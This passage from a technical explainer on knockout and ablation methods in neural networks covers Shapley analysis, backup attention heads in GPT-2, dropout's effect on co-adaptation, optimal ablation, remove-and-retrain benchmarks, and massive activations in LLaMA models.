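| Cost of removing one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction of the pair | −1 | 1 | 0 |

### Joint removals in yeast and worms

Removing one element at a time from a biological system often has little effect, so neuroscientists developed an approach that disables several at once. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which calculates each element's contribution from such experiments.

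Kaufman and colleagues applied it to five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet light. The team had data for 21 of the 32 possible combinations of intact and missing genes, and used a statistical model to predict the rest. They wrote survival as a sum of terms, as in the two-component example, and kept only the largest terms. One gene, *RAD18*, appeared in every remaining term, so the formula predicts no repair without it. The others could partly compensate for one another. With *REV3* and *ELG1* both missing, for example, the predicted performance was 0.17 on a scale where normal yeast scores 1.

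Kaufman and colleagues also reanalyzed experiments on a worm that finds food by following chemicals. Eight pairs of sensory neurons can be left intact or removed in 256 combinations, of which researchers had tested 31. Two of the pairs, ASE and ASH, had a negative interaction for three of the four chemicals. ASE helped the worm approach the chemical and ASH hindered it, so the two were probably not redundant. Kaufman and colleagues concluded that they suppress each other. The interaction measure can't distinguish two components that duplicate each other's work from two that oppose each other.

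Both analyses depend on predicted results for most or a large share of the combinations. The team's statistical model explained about 80% of the variation for yeast and 65 to 80% for worms when tested on experiments they had left out.

### A neuron that looked unimportant

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and joint removals in a 19-neuron network that played the video game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people.

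Removing neuron 0 together with all 11 of its connections had almost no effect on the score. But cutting just one of those connections, the one from neuron 0 to itself, did more damage than any other single cut.

Neuron 0 represented the action "do nothing". One of the network's inputs excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Without that self-connection, neuron 0 became so active that the network chose "do nothing" over the other actions, and the player stopped moving. Also cutting the connection from the exciting input restored the score. The self-connection was therefore necessary only while that input was connected, much like the resistor in Gregory's radio. Neuroscientists have seen similar recoveries after a second lesion in animals, and call this the Sprague effect.

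Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value of any neuron in the network. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals gave a biased ranking, but I think the two methods measure different things. The single removal correctly showed that the otherwise intact network could play about as well without neuron 0. The Shapley value averages a neuron's contribution over networks that are missing, on average, half of the other 18 neurons. A high value can therefore reflect a component's importance in badly damaged networks that never occur in normal use.

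### Finding a backup by removing what it backs up

Researchers who already know the main components can look for their backups more directly. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues developed, measures the damage from removing each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing the main components. Let $E(u)$ be the damage from removing candidate $u$ alone, and $E(u \mid S)$ the further damage from removing it when the main components $S$ are already missing. The score is

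$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S) - E(u).$$

If either A or B suffices, removing B does no damage while A is present and 1 unit of damage once A is gone, so B's score is 1. If both are required, removing B does 1 unit of damage while A is present and none once A is gone, so its score is −1. A component that is equally important in both conditions scores 0. In a language model, the damage is the change in the scores of all possible next words, with more weight on the more likely words, so measuring it doesn't require the right answer.

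Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the main components. Removing the name movers and their eight known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. They then ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by growth and calculated how often a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup, where guessing would give 0.5.

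| Ranking method | Backup ranked higher |
| --- | --- |
| Damage from removing the head in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best estimate of a head's effect in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Damage after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in damage | 0.941 |

The growth depended on which heads were missing. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. Even with the right heads removed, only four of the eight backups ranked in the top eight, and six ranked in the top 20.

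The backups can also be identified in the intact network more accurately than the 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracked that of the name movers scored 0.93, without removing anything. Gong's proof that a dormant backup can look like an irrelevant component does not rule this out, because it applies to measurements of one component at a time and this ranking uses relationships between components. However, removing the heads this ranking selected reproduced the effect of removing the known backups less well than removing the heads selected by growth did.

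The team also checked whether the backups filled a gap in the known circuit, which is the set of components thought to carry out the task. They kept only the circuit's heads active and measured how much removing the name movers lowered its score. The circuit's incompleteness is the difference between this drop and the full model's drop. If the score fell by 0.8 in the circuit and 0.3 in the full model, for example, the incompleteness would be 0.5. Adding the eight heads with the highest growth reduced it from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50. Choosing heads by how much damage their removal did once the name movers were gone reduced it further, to 0.18. That method was worse at identifying the backups, however, so a circuit can respond correctly to a removal without containing the right components.

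The evidence beyond this task is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with more growth tended to do more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, adding heads selected by growth worked better than adding random heads, and in five of the eight it also worked better than adding other heads of the same type.

### Necessary for one task or for everything

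A joint knockout can show that a set of components is necessary without showing that every member is. If removing A stops a behavior, removing A together with ten idle components will usually stop it too. The set may also be necessary for many other behaviors.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested both problems in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each task, the researchers scored every attention head and feed-forward layer on 1,000 examples. The circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. The researchers then removed the circuit and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random set of components of the same size and composition.

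Removing a task's circuit did more damage than removing the random set on all six tasks except logic. But removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage. With one method of scoring components, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, and with a second method, by 5.4 points more. The circuits were necessary for their tasks largely because they contained components that the model needed for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward layers.

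Circuits made of individual units were much more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own units lowered performance on it by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's units did. But the units that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. This could be because the model uses different units for different examples of the same task, although errors in the scores could also contribute.

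The circuit found depended heavily on the scoring method. For whole heads and layers, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while circuits for two different tasks shared 56% when the same method found both. Removing either method's circuit could do serious damage, so passing a necessity test does not show that a circuit is the only one for the task, or the right one.

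### Too many combinations

Testing every combination of components would avoid guessing which ones belong together, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders instead of computing exact Shapley values because their 19 neurons have 524,288 combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 9 quadrillion sets of 11, the total number of name movers and backups.

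Conditional co-ablation avoids this search because the researcher supplies the main components. Scoring 141 candidates took 283 runs over the test sentences, plus one run of the intact model. The method works well for preemption, where the main component often does enough in the intact network for researchers to find it. With overdetermination, all the components may look equally unimportant, and Mueller points out that researchers then don't know where to start. A common compromise is to remove the component whose removal does the most damage, then repeat the search, but this doesn't help if no single removal does any damage. Removing each component in turn and rescoring all the others would find redundant pairs, but not three components that can each do the job alone.

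### Why joint knockouts don't replace retraining

Joint knockouts, like single knockouts, test only the trained network. A model trained without GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups would still have 133 other heads, and some of those might learn to copy names. Learning this would have reduced the loss less in the original model, where other heads already did it.

Likewise, if a trained network needs both components A and B only because they adapted to each other during training, a network trained with B alone might work well.

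Shapley values have the same limitation, because they describe the weights that training happened to produce. In the two-input example, if performance is 1 minus the loss, each input's Shapley value equals its weight, so the inputs get values of 3 and −2 in one network and 0.5 each in the other.

Researchers could instead define $v(S)$ as the performance of a network trained from scratch with only the components in $S$. In the two-input example, either input would then be enough, and each would have a value of one half whatever the original weights were. But every combination would need its own training run, so five components would require training 32 networks, or 160 with five random starts each.

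## Does dropout stop units from depending on one another?

Training a separate network for every combination of components soon becomes impractical, but dropout trains a single network with many combinations by switching off a random set of units at each training step. Its inventors argued that this prevents co-adaptation, because no unit can rely on another being present. Later work supports the narrower claim that dropout penalizes heavy dependence on any one unit. Units can still depend on one another, and some of the network's protection against losing a unit may come from storing the same information several times.

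### How dropout works

For each training example, dropout makes a new random selection of units, keeping each unit with probability $p$ and setting the outputs of the others to zero. The network predicts with the selected units, and the training step adjusts only the weights that were in use. A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ possible selections, which all share one set of weights.

When half of the units are missing, the next layer receives about half of its usual input. A common remedy is to divide the surviving outputs by $p$ during training. With $p = 0.5$, a unit that would normally output 3 sends either 0 or 6, which still averages 3. After training, all the units stay on and nothing needs rescaling. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012), which introduced dropout, halved the weights after training instead.

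Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) argue in *Dropout* that ordinary training can lead a unit to correct the mistakes of particular other units, because it changes each weight in whatever way lowers the loss, given what all the other units are doing. Such co-adapted units can fit the training data very well but tend to fail on new data. With dropout, those other units are often missing, so each unit has to be useful alone or alongside many different sets of units.

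"Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting" compares units that depend on one another to people in a conspiracy. Ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause trouble than one plot of fifty. If each person independently does their part with probability 0.9, the large plot works 0.5% of the time. Each small one works 59% of the time, and at least one of the ten almost always works.

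Dropout clearly improved accuracy in these early networks. In Hinton's ImageNet experiment, applying it to one layer cut the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%. That doesn't show why it worked, since many other ways of restraining a network's weights also improve accuracy on new data. Srivastava and colleagues provided more direct evidence by training two networks to reproduce handwritten digits, one with dropout and one without. The units trained with dropout responded to recognizable strokes, edges and spots, while those trained without it had no obvious meaning. Both networks reproduced new digits about equally well. But units that look meaningful may still depend on one another, and knocking out units in both networks would have tested that dependence more directly.

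### Dropout in the two-input network

The two-input network shows what dropout does to the weights. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be random multipliers that equal $1/p$ when dropout keeps an input and 0 when it doesn't. Each has a mean of 1 and a variance of $(1-p)/p$. The network predicts $(r_1 w_1 + r_2 w_2)x$, and the correct output is $x$. The expected squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance, so the average loss during training is

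$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is a penalty on large weights. In a perfect network, $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ are also the losses from knocking out each input, so dropout penalizes the network in proportion to the sum of these losses.

At $p = 0.5$, the slope with respect to each weight is zero when $w_1 = w_2 = 1 - w_1 - w_2$, which gives $w_1 = w_2 = 1/3$.

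| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Loss with both inputs | Average loss under dropout | Loss after knocking out $x_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (3, −2) | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| (1/3, 1/3) | 1/9 | 1/3 | 4/9 |

Dropout gives the weights (3, −2) a very high loss, as its inventors intended. It also removes the effect of the random starting weights. Ordinary training never changes the difference between the two weights. With dropout and a step size of 0.1, that difference shrinks by an average of 20% at each step, so every run moves toward the same weights.

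After losing $x_1$, however, the network trained with dropout, whose weights are (1/3, 1/3), has a larger loss than the network in the table with weights (0.5, 0.5). Dropout has made the weights too small for a network with both inputs present, and removing one makes the prediction smaller still. During training, the surviving input was doubled to compensate, so the network predicted $2x/3$ and its loss was only 1/9. An ordinary knockout doesn't include this doubling, so the prediction falls to $x/3$ and the loss rises to 4/9. This mismatch matters much less in a layer of several hundred units, where losing one barely changes the total.

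Dropout also changes how much the loss rises when the network is retrained without $x_1$. A network trained with dropout on $x_2$ alone learns a weight of 0.5 and has a loss of 1/4. The two-input network has a loss of 1/9, so the rise is 5/36, or about 0.14, whereas without dropout it was zero. The second input adds no information, but it now lowers the loss because it can still be present when dropout removes the other.

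### Copies and backups

Similar mathematics applies to larger networks. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, studied networks with a single output, a squared-error loss and dropout in the last hidden layer. If $c_j$ is the contribution of unit $j$ to the output, then

$$\text{average loss under dropout} = \text{ordinary loss} + \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j \overline{c_j^2},$$

where the bar means an average over the training examples. To check that this penalty explains what dropout does, they trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits with the penalty and no dropout. Test accuracy was above 88%, about the same as with dropout, compared with 79% with neither.

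The formula covers only dropout's effect on the average loss. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020) separates this effect from a second one, which comes from the randomness that dropout adds to each training step.

A network can lower the penalty by copying units. If one unit contributes 6 to the output, the sum of squares is 36, but if six identical units contribute 1 each, the sum is only 6. Srivastava and colleagues called this "a poor solution", because making copies is an inefficient way to protect a message against noise. Zhang and Xu nevertheless found that, with dropout, the incoming weights of many hidden units lined up in a few shared directions, so the network behaved like a narrower one with several near-copies of each unit. This happened even from starting weights that produce no such grouping in ordinary training.

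*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (2018) shows that when a linear network with one hidden layer reaches the lowest possible dropout loss, its hidden units contribute equally by one measure. That measure is the size of a unit's incoming weights multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights.

Copies would make a network robust without making its units independent in any interesting sense.

Helmbold and Long (2016) challenge the argument more directly in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, where they prove that dropout can favor weights that work only together. In their simplest case, the two inputs and the correct output are either all 1 or all 0. They apply dropout to the inputs and the hidden units with $p = 0.5$. If a network merely adds the inputs, its output varies with how many of them dropout keeps.

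A better arrangement uses one hidden unit that passes on $x_1$ and another that computes $x_2 - x_1$, or zero if the difference is negative. With both inputs present, only the first unit is active. If dropout removes $x_1$, the second unit becomes active and supplies the same signal. The units' total is therefore the same whenever at least one input remains. Using many copies of this pair also protects against losing hidden units.

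As the network gets wider, the average dropout loss of this arrangement approaches 1/10, while no network without negative weights can get below 1/8. In a wide enough network, every set of weights that minimizes the dropout loss therefore includes some negative ones. Helmbold and Long say this use of negative weights is arguably a form of co-adaptation.

The second hidden unit is a dormant backup, so training with random removals can favor the kind of component that single knockouts miss. However, the proof describes the best possible weights, which training may not find.

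### Independent errors, similar units

Dropout can still make units more independent in another way, by making their errors less alike. *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025) derives how a two-layer network learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network from examples whose answers contain random errors. In one case, two hidden units had to learn what a single teacher unit does. Without dropout, both units trained on the same examples and picked up similar errors. With dropout, they trained together only part of the time, so their errors differed more and partly canceled when the network added their outputs. Each unit matched the teacher less closely than it did without dropout, but the whole network did better.

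This benefit depends on the noise. When the answers contained no errors, the best setting was close to no dropout at all.

Too much dropout also kept hidden units from specializing. When the network and the teacher had the same number of hidden units, ordinary training eventually led each unit to specialize in imitating one teacher unit. Below a critical value of $p$, the units never specialized, and each stayed equally similar to all the teacher units. This result is for very small learning rates. Dropout can therefore make units' errors less alike while keeping their functions more alike. Its inventors used "preventing co-adaptation" to mean only the first effect.

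### Knocking out more units than dropout did

If dropout protects a network by encouraging copies, the protection should have a limit. Morcos and colleagues predicted that a network that memorizes its training data would make just enough copies to survive the dropout rate used in training. They trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, some with the true labels and some with random ones, then knocked out more and more units.

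All the networks lost little training accuracy up to the dropout rate they had trained with. Beyond that rate, accuracy soon fell sharply in the networks trained on random labels. The networks trained on true labels held up much better, and about equally well whatever their dropout rate.

A calculation shows how copying could produce such a limit. Suppose a network stores a copy of each piece of information in each of three units, and needs 20 pieces to label an image correctly. If we remove 10% of the units at random, a given piece disappears with probability $0.1^3$, and all 20 survive 98% of the time. If we remove half of the units, all 20 survive only 7% of the time.

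Morcos and colleagues did not look for the copies, so another kind of redundancy could explain the result. But the experiment shows that dropout didn't give the memorizing networks general robustness. Raising the dropout rate also made little difference to the extra robustness of the other networks, which suggests that this robustness came from learning real patterns.

### Splitting a network between layers

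The original argument was mainly about units in the same layer, but units in successive layers can co-adapt too. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested this by splitting trained networks. They trained an eight-layer network to recognize 500 kinds of object in ImageNet photographs, and it reached 62.5% accuracy. They then kept the first few layers fixed, reset the layers above to random weights, and retrained those upper layers on the same photographs.

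Keeping the first one, two or seven layers had no effect on accuracy. Keeping the first three to six lowered it, most at four and five and only slightly at six. When the researchers let all the layers learn, accuracy returned to about its original level no matter how many layers they had kept.

Good weights for the upper layers existed, because the original upper layers had worked with the same lower ones, but training failed to find weights as good. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that layers in the middle of the network had adapted to each other in a way that training the upper ones alone couldn't recover. Each network took nine and a half days to train, so they had only a few runs for each split.

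The networks used dropout, but only in layers 6 and 7. Splits just above those layers did little or no harm, as one would expect if dropout prevented co-adaptation there. But those splits also left only one or two layers to relearn, and Yosinski and colleagues thought this made the task easier. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it didn't include a version trained without dropout. It does show that dropout in part of a network doesn't prevent co-adaptation elsewhere.

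The experiment also shows a problem with removing a component and then fine-tuning. If a researcher retrains only some of the remaining layers, poor performance may mean that it is hard to train those layers to work with the fixed ones, even if the component itself is easy to replace.

### Dropping whole layers and heads

Some methods drop larger components during training in the same way. Stochastic depth (2016) skips random layers of a residual network. LayerDrop (2019) does this in transformers, so that engineers can later remove layers without fine-tuning. DropHead (2020) drops whole attention heads.

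Randomly skipping layers during training changes what a layer knockout tests. If training skips each of 12 layers with probability 0.2, an average of 2.4 layers are missing at each step, and all 12 are present only 7% of the time. Exactly one layer is missing in about a fifth of the steps. Knocking out one layer of the finished network therefore repeats a condition that occurred throughout its training, whereas a normally trained network never ran with a layer missing.

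### Choosing which units to remove

Training with random removal favors networks with redundant components. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) tried the opposite, training small language models to run with only a few units chosen for each input. Extra weights, called gates, score the units and attention heads, and only the $k$ highest-scoring ones in each group stay on. Training minimizes the sum of two losses, one for the full model and one for the model restricted to the chosen components. After training, the researchers discard the gates and run an ordinary transformer.

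They trained models of about 3 million parameters on simple children's stories, with $k$ between 1 and 8. To see how concentrated the models' computations were, they used an automatic method that deletes connections that have little effect on a task. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, 79 connections remained in the normal model and between 30 and 70 in the self-ablated ones. The self-ablated models' units were also somewhat easier to explain, with an average score of 0.46 on an automated test, compared with 0.41 for the normal model's.

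Ferrao and colleagues say in their summary that self-ablation did not compromise language modeling, but their measurements show that it made the models clearly worse at predicting text. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97, an increase of 13% to 22%. Weaker models might also have fewer important connections simply because they do the task less well. Still, the results suggest that the choice of what to remove during training matters as much as whether anything is removed, since dropout tends to spread a function across several units while self-ablation seems to concentrate it in a few.

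### Why language models have mostly abandoned dropout

BERT, GPT-2 and T5, three influential language models from 2018 to 2020, all used a dropout rate of 10%. Developers of later large models have mostly stopped using dropout. It helps most when a network would otherwise overfit, meaning it learns accidental details of its training examples. Language models often process each text only once during pretraining, so they overfit very little.

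Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether dropout still helps when training uses each text only once. They trained BERT models and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) with dropout rates between 0 and 30%. Without dropout, the models predicted text better, the Pythia models did better on grammar, and the BERT models did better at answering questions. Higher dropout rates did more harm, and using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it. These results apply to single-pass training. Liu and colleagues turned dropout on for all their BERT models during fine-tuning, which repeated the same examples.

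Liu and colleagues also looked for signs that dropout changes how a model stores facts. An editing method called MEND, which alters weights to replace one fact with another, succeeded more often in BERT models trained without dropout. A second method, which alters the model's internal signals instead, worked equally well with and without dropout. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit can miss some of them. Because the results are mixed, this explanation is only plausible. Knocking out the units that seem to store a fact, in models trained with and without dropout, would test it more directly.

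Much of the research on knockouts in language models used GPT-2, which was trained with dropout, so its results may overstate the redundancy of newer models. But dropout can't be the only source of robustness, because McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it.

### What this means for knockouts

Training with dropout solves one problem with knockouts. Setting a component's output to zero can give the rest of the network an input unlike those it received in training, but a network trained with dropout has received zeros from that component many times. This benefit doesn't necessarily extend to other replacement values, such as the component's average output or its output on another input, because dropout doesn't substitute those values during training.

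The drawback is that training with removals produces a different network. In the two-input example, knocking out $x_1$ after training with dropout raises the loss by 1/3, whatever the random start. In a normally trained network, the same knockout can raise the loss by 0, 1 or 9, and we can't work out which from the dropout result.

Adding dropout after training doesn't avoid this problem. If we fine-tune the network with weights (3, −2) using dropout and a step size of 0.1, the difference between the weights shrinks from 5 to about 0.5 in ten steps on average. Knocking out an input then does much less damage, because fine-tuning has removed most of the co-adaptation we wanted the knockout to measure.

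## Why can removing a component do more damage than training without it?

Knocking out a component hurts performance at least as much as retraining without it if training works well and the smaller design can reproduce the knocked-out network. The two drops in performance can be nearly equal, or the drop from the knockout can be more than ten times as large. Researchers have traced large gaps to three causes. The value that replaces the component's output may be unlike anything the later layers received during training, the remaining weights may work only when the component is there, or removing the component may cut off information that other parts of the network were passing along.

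### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to minimize spoofing, the part of the damage that comes from the replacement value itself.

Let $f(x)$ be the intact network's output on input $x$, and let $f(x, a)$ be its output when a researcher fixes the component's output at the value $a$. The average damage from using $a$ is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f(x, a), f(x))\big].$$

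Optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ that minimizes $g$. The loss compares the ablated network's outputs with the intact network's, not with the correct answers, so a knockout that corrected some of the network's mistakes would still count as damage.

A replacement that ignores the input can't do less damage on average than the best constant, because it is either a constant itself, like zero or the mean, or a random choice among constants, like a resampled output.

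Suppose a component outputs 5 on three quarters of inputs and 13 on the rest, so its mean output is 7. A later unit outputs 1 when the component's output differs from 5 by more than 1, and 0 otherwise. Replacing the component's output with either 0 or the mean makes the later unit always output 1, which is wrong on 75% of inputs. Replacing it with the component's output on another randomly chosen input makes the unit wrong on 37.5%. Replacing it with 5 makes the unit wrong only on the 25% of inputs where the component would have output 13, and only this 25% is due to lost information.

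In a real network, the best constant is a long list of numbers with no formula, so Li and Janson started from the mean and adjusted it by gradient descent. They tested every attention head and feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. They also tried a replacement that depends on the input, swapping the component's output for its output on the same sentence with different names. This changes very little, but researchers have to design the matching sentences by hand for each task.

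| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of the damage from this replacement (median component) | Rank correlation with damage from the matched sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled output | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Output on a matched sentence | 88.9% | 1 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Replacing the median component's output with zero did nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant, and using the mean did three times as much. Most of the damage researchers measure with zero or the mean is therefore avoidable. The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. The ranking from zero ablation agreed only moderately with the ranking from matched sentences, while the ranking from the best constant agreed with it most closely. The best constant also did slightly less damage than matched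 sentences, although the proof does not guarantee that it will do less damage than replacements that depend on the input.

The comparison did not include networks retrained without each component, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between knockout and retraining the best constant would close. Optimal ablation can also miss a component's contribution, because a constant can carry information that holds for every sentence, though not information specific to one. In the Mary and John sentences, for example, the next word is always a name, and the best constant could include a signal for that. A component that supplied only that signal would appear to contribute nothing.

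### Removing inputs and retraining

Another way to deal with unfamiliar replacement values is to train a new network on them. Sara Hooker and colleagues took this approach in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". (The Hooker of Hooker and Mentch is a different researcher.)

ROAR tests attribution methods, which estimate how much each input feature, such as a pixel, contributed to a network's answer. It deletes the pixels a method ranks highest from both the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Retraining is needed because images with blank patches are unlike the original network's training data, so that network's accuracy could fall because of the patches even if the deleted pixels were useless. The new network has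 trained on images with blank patches, so any loss of accuracy should reflect missing information.

According to Tian, retraining in this way overturned the ranking of the attribution methods. A method's rank therefore depended on whether the network was retrained to adjust to the deletions.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests an attribution method's explanation of one network on a different, retrained network. Li and Janson's definition of importance excludes retraining, because it lets the researcher change only the component's output.

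When the two-input network has weights (1, 0), it ignores $x_2$, so a correct attribution method ranks $x_1$ first. But a network retrained without $x_1$ does as well as one retrained without $x_2$, so the correct ranking and its reverse would get the same ROAR score.

A retrained network can also learn from the pattern of deletions. An attribution method selects different pixels in each image, so the blank patches in a photograph of a bird may trace the bird's outline. A new network could learn to recognize birds from those outlines, and its accuracy would stay high even though the method had found the right pixels. ROAR is therefore better for finding which inputs contain information that the others lack than for finding which inputs a given network uses.

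### Four numbers that a language model can't lose

Knocking out a component can ruin a network's performance even when the component carries almost no information about the input. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found an extreme case in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, keeps 4,096 numbers, called activations, in its residual stream for each token. Their median size is about 0.2, but in a short sentence up to four are far larger, and the largest is over 2,000.

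Sun and colleagues call an activation massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations always occur in the same two of the 4,096 hidden dimensions, and only on the first token and the first period or line break. They appear suddenly after the second layer, stay nearly constant through most of the network and shrink in the last few layers.

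The researchers changed these activations at the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the model run normally. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five sets of questions.

| Change to the massive activations | LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | LLaMA2-13B, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
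| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

When the massive activations were set to zero, both models did slightly worse than guessing, which would score about 40% on these questions. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm.

Replacing massive activations with their mean works because they hardly vary. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. It acts as a bias, a fixed number that the later layers have learned to use.

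Normalization helps explain why setting a large activation to zero does so much damage. Before each attention layer, the model divides a token's activations by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size. Suppose a token has one activation of 2,560 and 4,095 others of size 0.5. The root mean square is about 40, so normalization shrinks the others to 0.0125, and the result is almost the same whatever the token is. If we set the large activation to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.5 and the others become 1, which is 80 times larger. The later layers then receive a strong signal about the token instead of the almost constant one they received in training.

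Replacing these activations with their mean suggests that they do nothing, but setting them to zero suggests that the model can't work without them. Together, the results show that the later layers need a large, steady signal that carries very little information about the text. The massive activations are therefore permissive, the term Otchy and colleagues used for brain areas. Optimal ablation wouldn't reveal this dependence, because it can't do more damage than using the mean.

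In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 18 models and found that not all of them depend on their massive activations. Setting these activations to zero raised Mistral-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.99 to about 26 million, but raised Falcon-2-11B's only from 4.91 to 5.28 and Phi-4's from 6.08 to 6.23. Replacing them with their mean did no measurable harm in any of these three models. Owen and colleagues found no clear predictor of which models will collapse, although collapse was somewhat more common where the massive activations appeared and disappeared abruptly.

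### Training models that never develop them

The collapse shows that LLaMA2's later layers depend on massive activations, but not that every language model has to develop them. To test whether models need them, Sun and colleagues looked at what the activations do for attention and gave a new model another way to do the same thing.

An attention head's weights on earlier tokens must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still copy from somewhere. In LLaMA2, heads put most of their weight on the tokens with massive activations. The values they copy from those tokens are nearly identical from text to text, so copying them effectively adds a constant to the head's output.

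Sun and colleagues supplied this constant directly. They gave each head an extra slot that does not belong to any token and has its own learned key $k'$ and value $v'$. (A token's key determines how much attention it attracts, and its value is what the head copies.) If the tokens have scores $s_i$ and values $v_i$, and the slot has the score $s'$, the head's output is

$$\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i + e^{s'} v'}{\sum_i e^{s_i} + e^{s'}}.$$

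If the terms $e^{s_i}$ add up to 2 and $e^{s'}$ is 98, the tokens provide only 2% of the output and the slot provides the rest. The slot's score depends on the current token, so the slot can provide most of the output for some tokens and almost none for others.

The team trained three versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps: a standard one, one with a learned extra token at the start of every text, and one with the extra slots. Only the version with the slots had no massive activations. All three scored 3.04 on new text. The paper calls this perplexity, but it is probably the loss, because a loss of 3.04 corresponds to a perplexity of about 21, which is much more plausible for GPT-2.

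Letting each head learn both a constant bias and when to use it prevented massive activations. Three simpler ways of adding a bias did not, including a slot whose key and value were fixed at zero and a learned constant added to each head's output.

The evidence that knocking out massive activations does unlimited damage and the evidence that retraining without them does none come from different models. The knockout does little harm in GPT-2, where Owen and colleagues found that setting massive activations to zero changed perplexity by less than 1%. To show a large gap between knockout and retraining, researchers need to prevent massive activations during training in the kind of model that collapses when they are removed.

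Owen and colleagues tried this by training a LLaMA model with a billion parameters. Adding the slots alone did not reduce the largest activation, which was 1,416 without them and 1,512 with them. Combining the slots with a method that limits the spread of the model's weights reduced it to 158. That model averaged 52.0% on a set of question-answering and reasoning tests, compared with 50.3% for the standard one. The improvement can't be attributed to the slots, since limiting the weights without them gave 52.5%. Still, the combined model had no massive activations and did at least as well as the standard one. Setting the massive activations to zero in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a released model of similar size, raised perplexity from 9.07 to 6,249.

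Their results for GPT-2 also show that models with equal loss can differ in ability. The extra slots again removed the massive activations, but throughout training the model scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages.

### Gates and normalization layers

Experiments on larger models have since used other changes to the design. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, put a gate after each attention head. If $Y$ is the head's output and $X$ is the current token's representation, the gated output is

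$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(X W),$$

where $W$ contains learned weights, $\sigma$ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A head whose output is 4 contributes only 0.2 if the gate is 0.05. With a gate, a head can contribute almost nothing without putting its attention on an uninformative token.

Gating reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. It also improved predictions, lowering perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 in a model with 15 billion parameters. The gates added 201 million weights, but adding the same number of weights as extra attention heads only lowered perplexity to 5.95. In a smaller model, Qiu and colleagues narrowed the feed-forward layers to keep the total number of weights the same, and the gated version still had slightly lower perplexity, 6.13 compared with 6.18.

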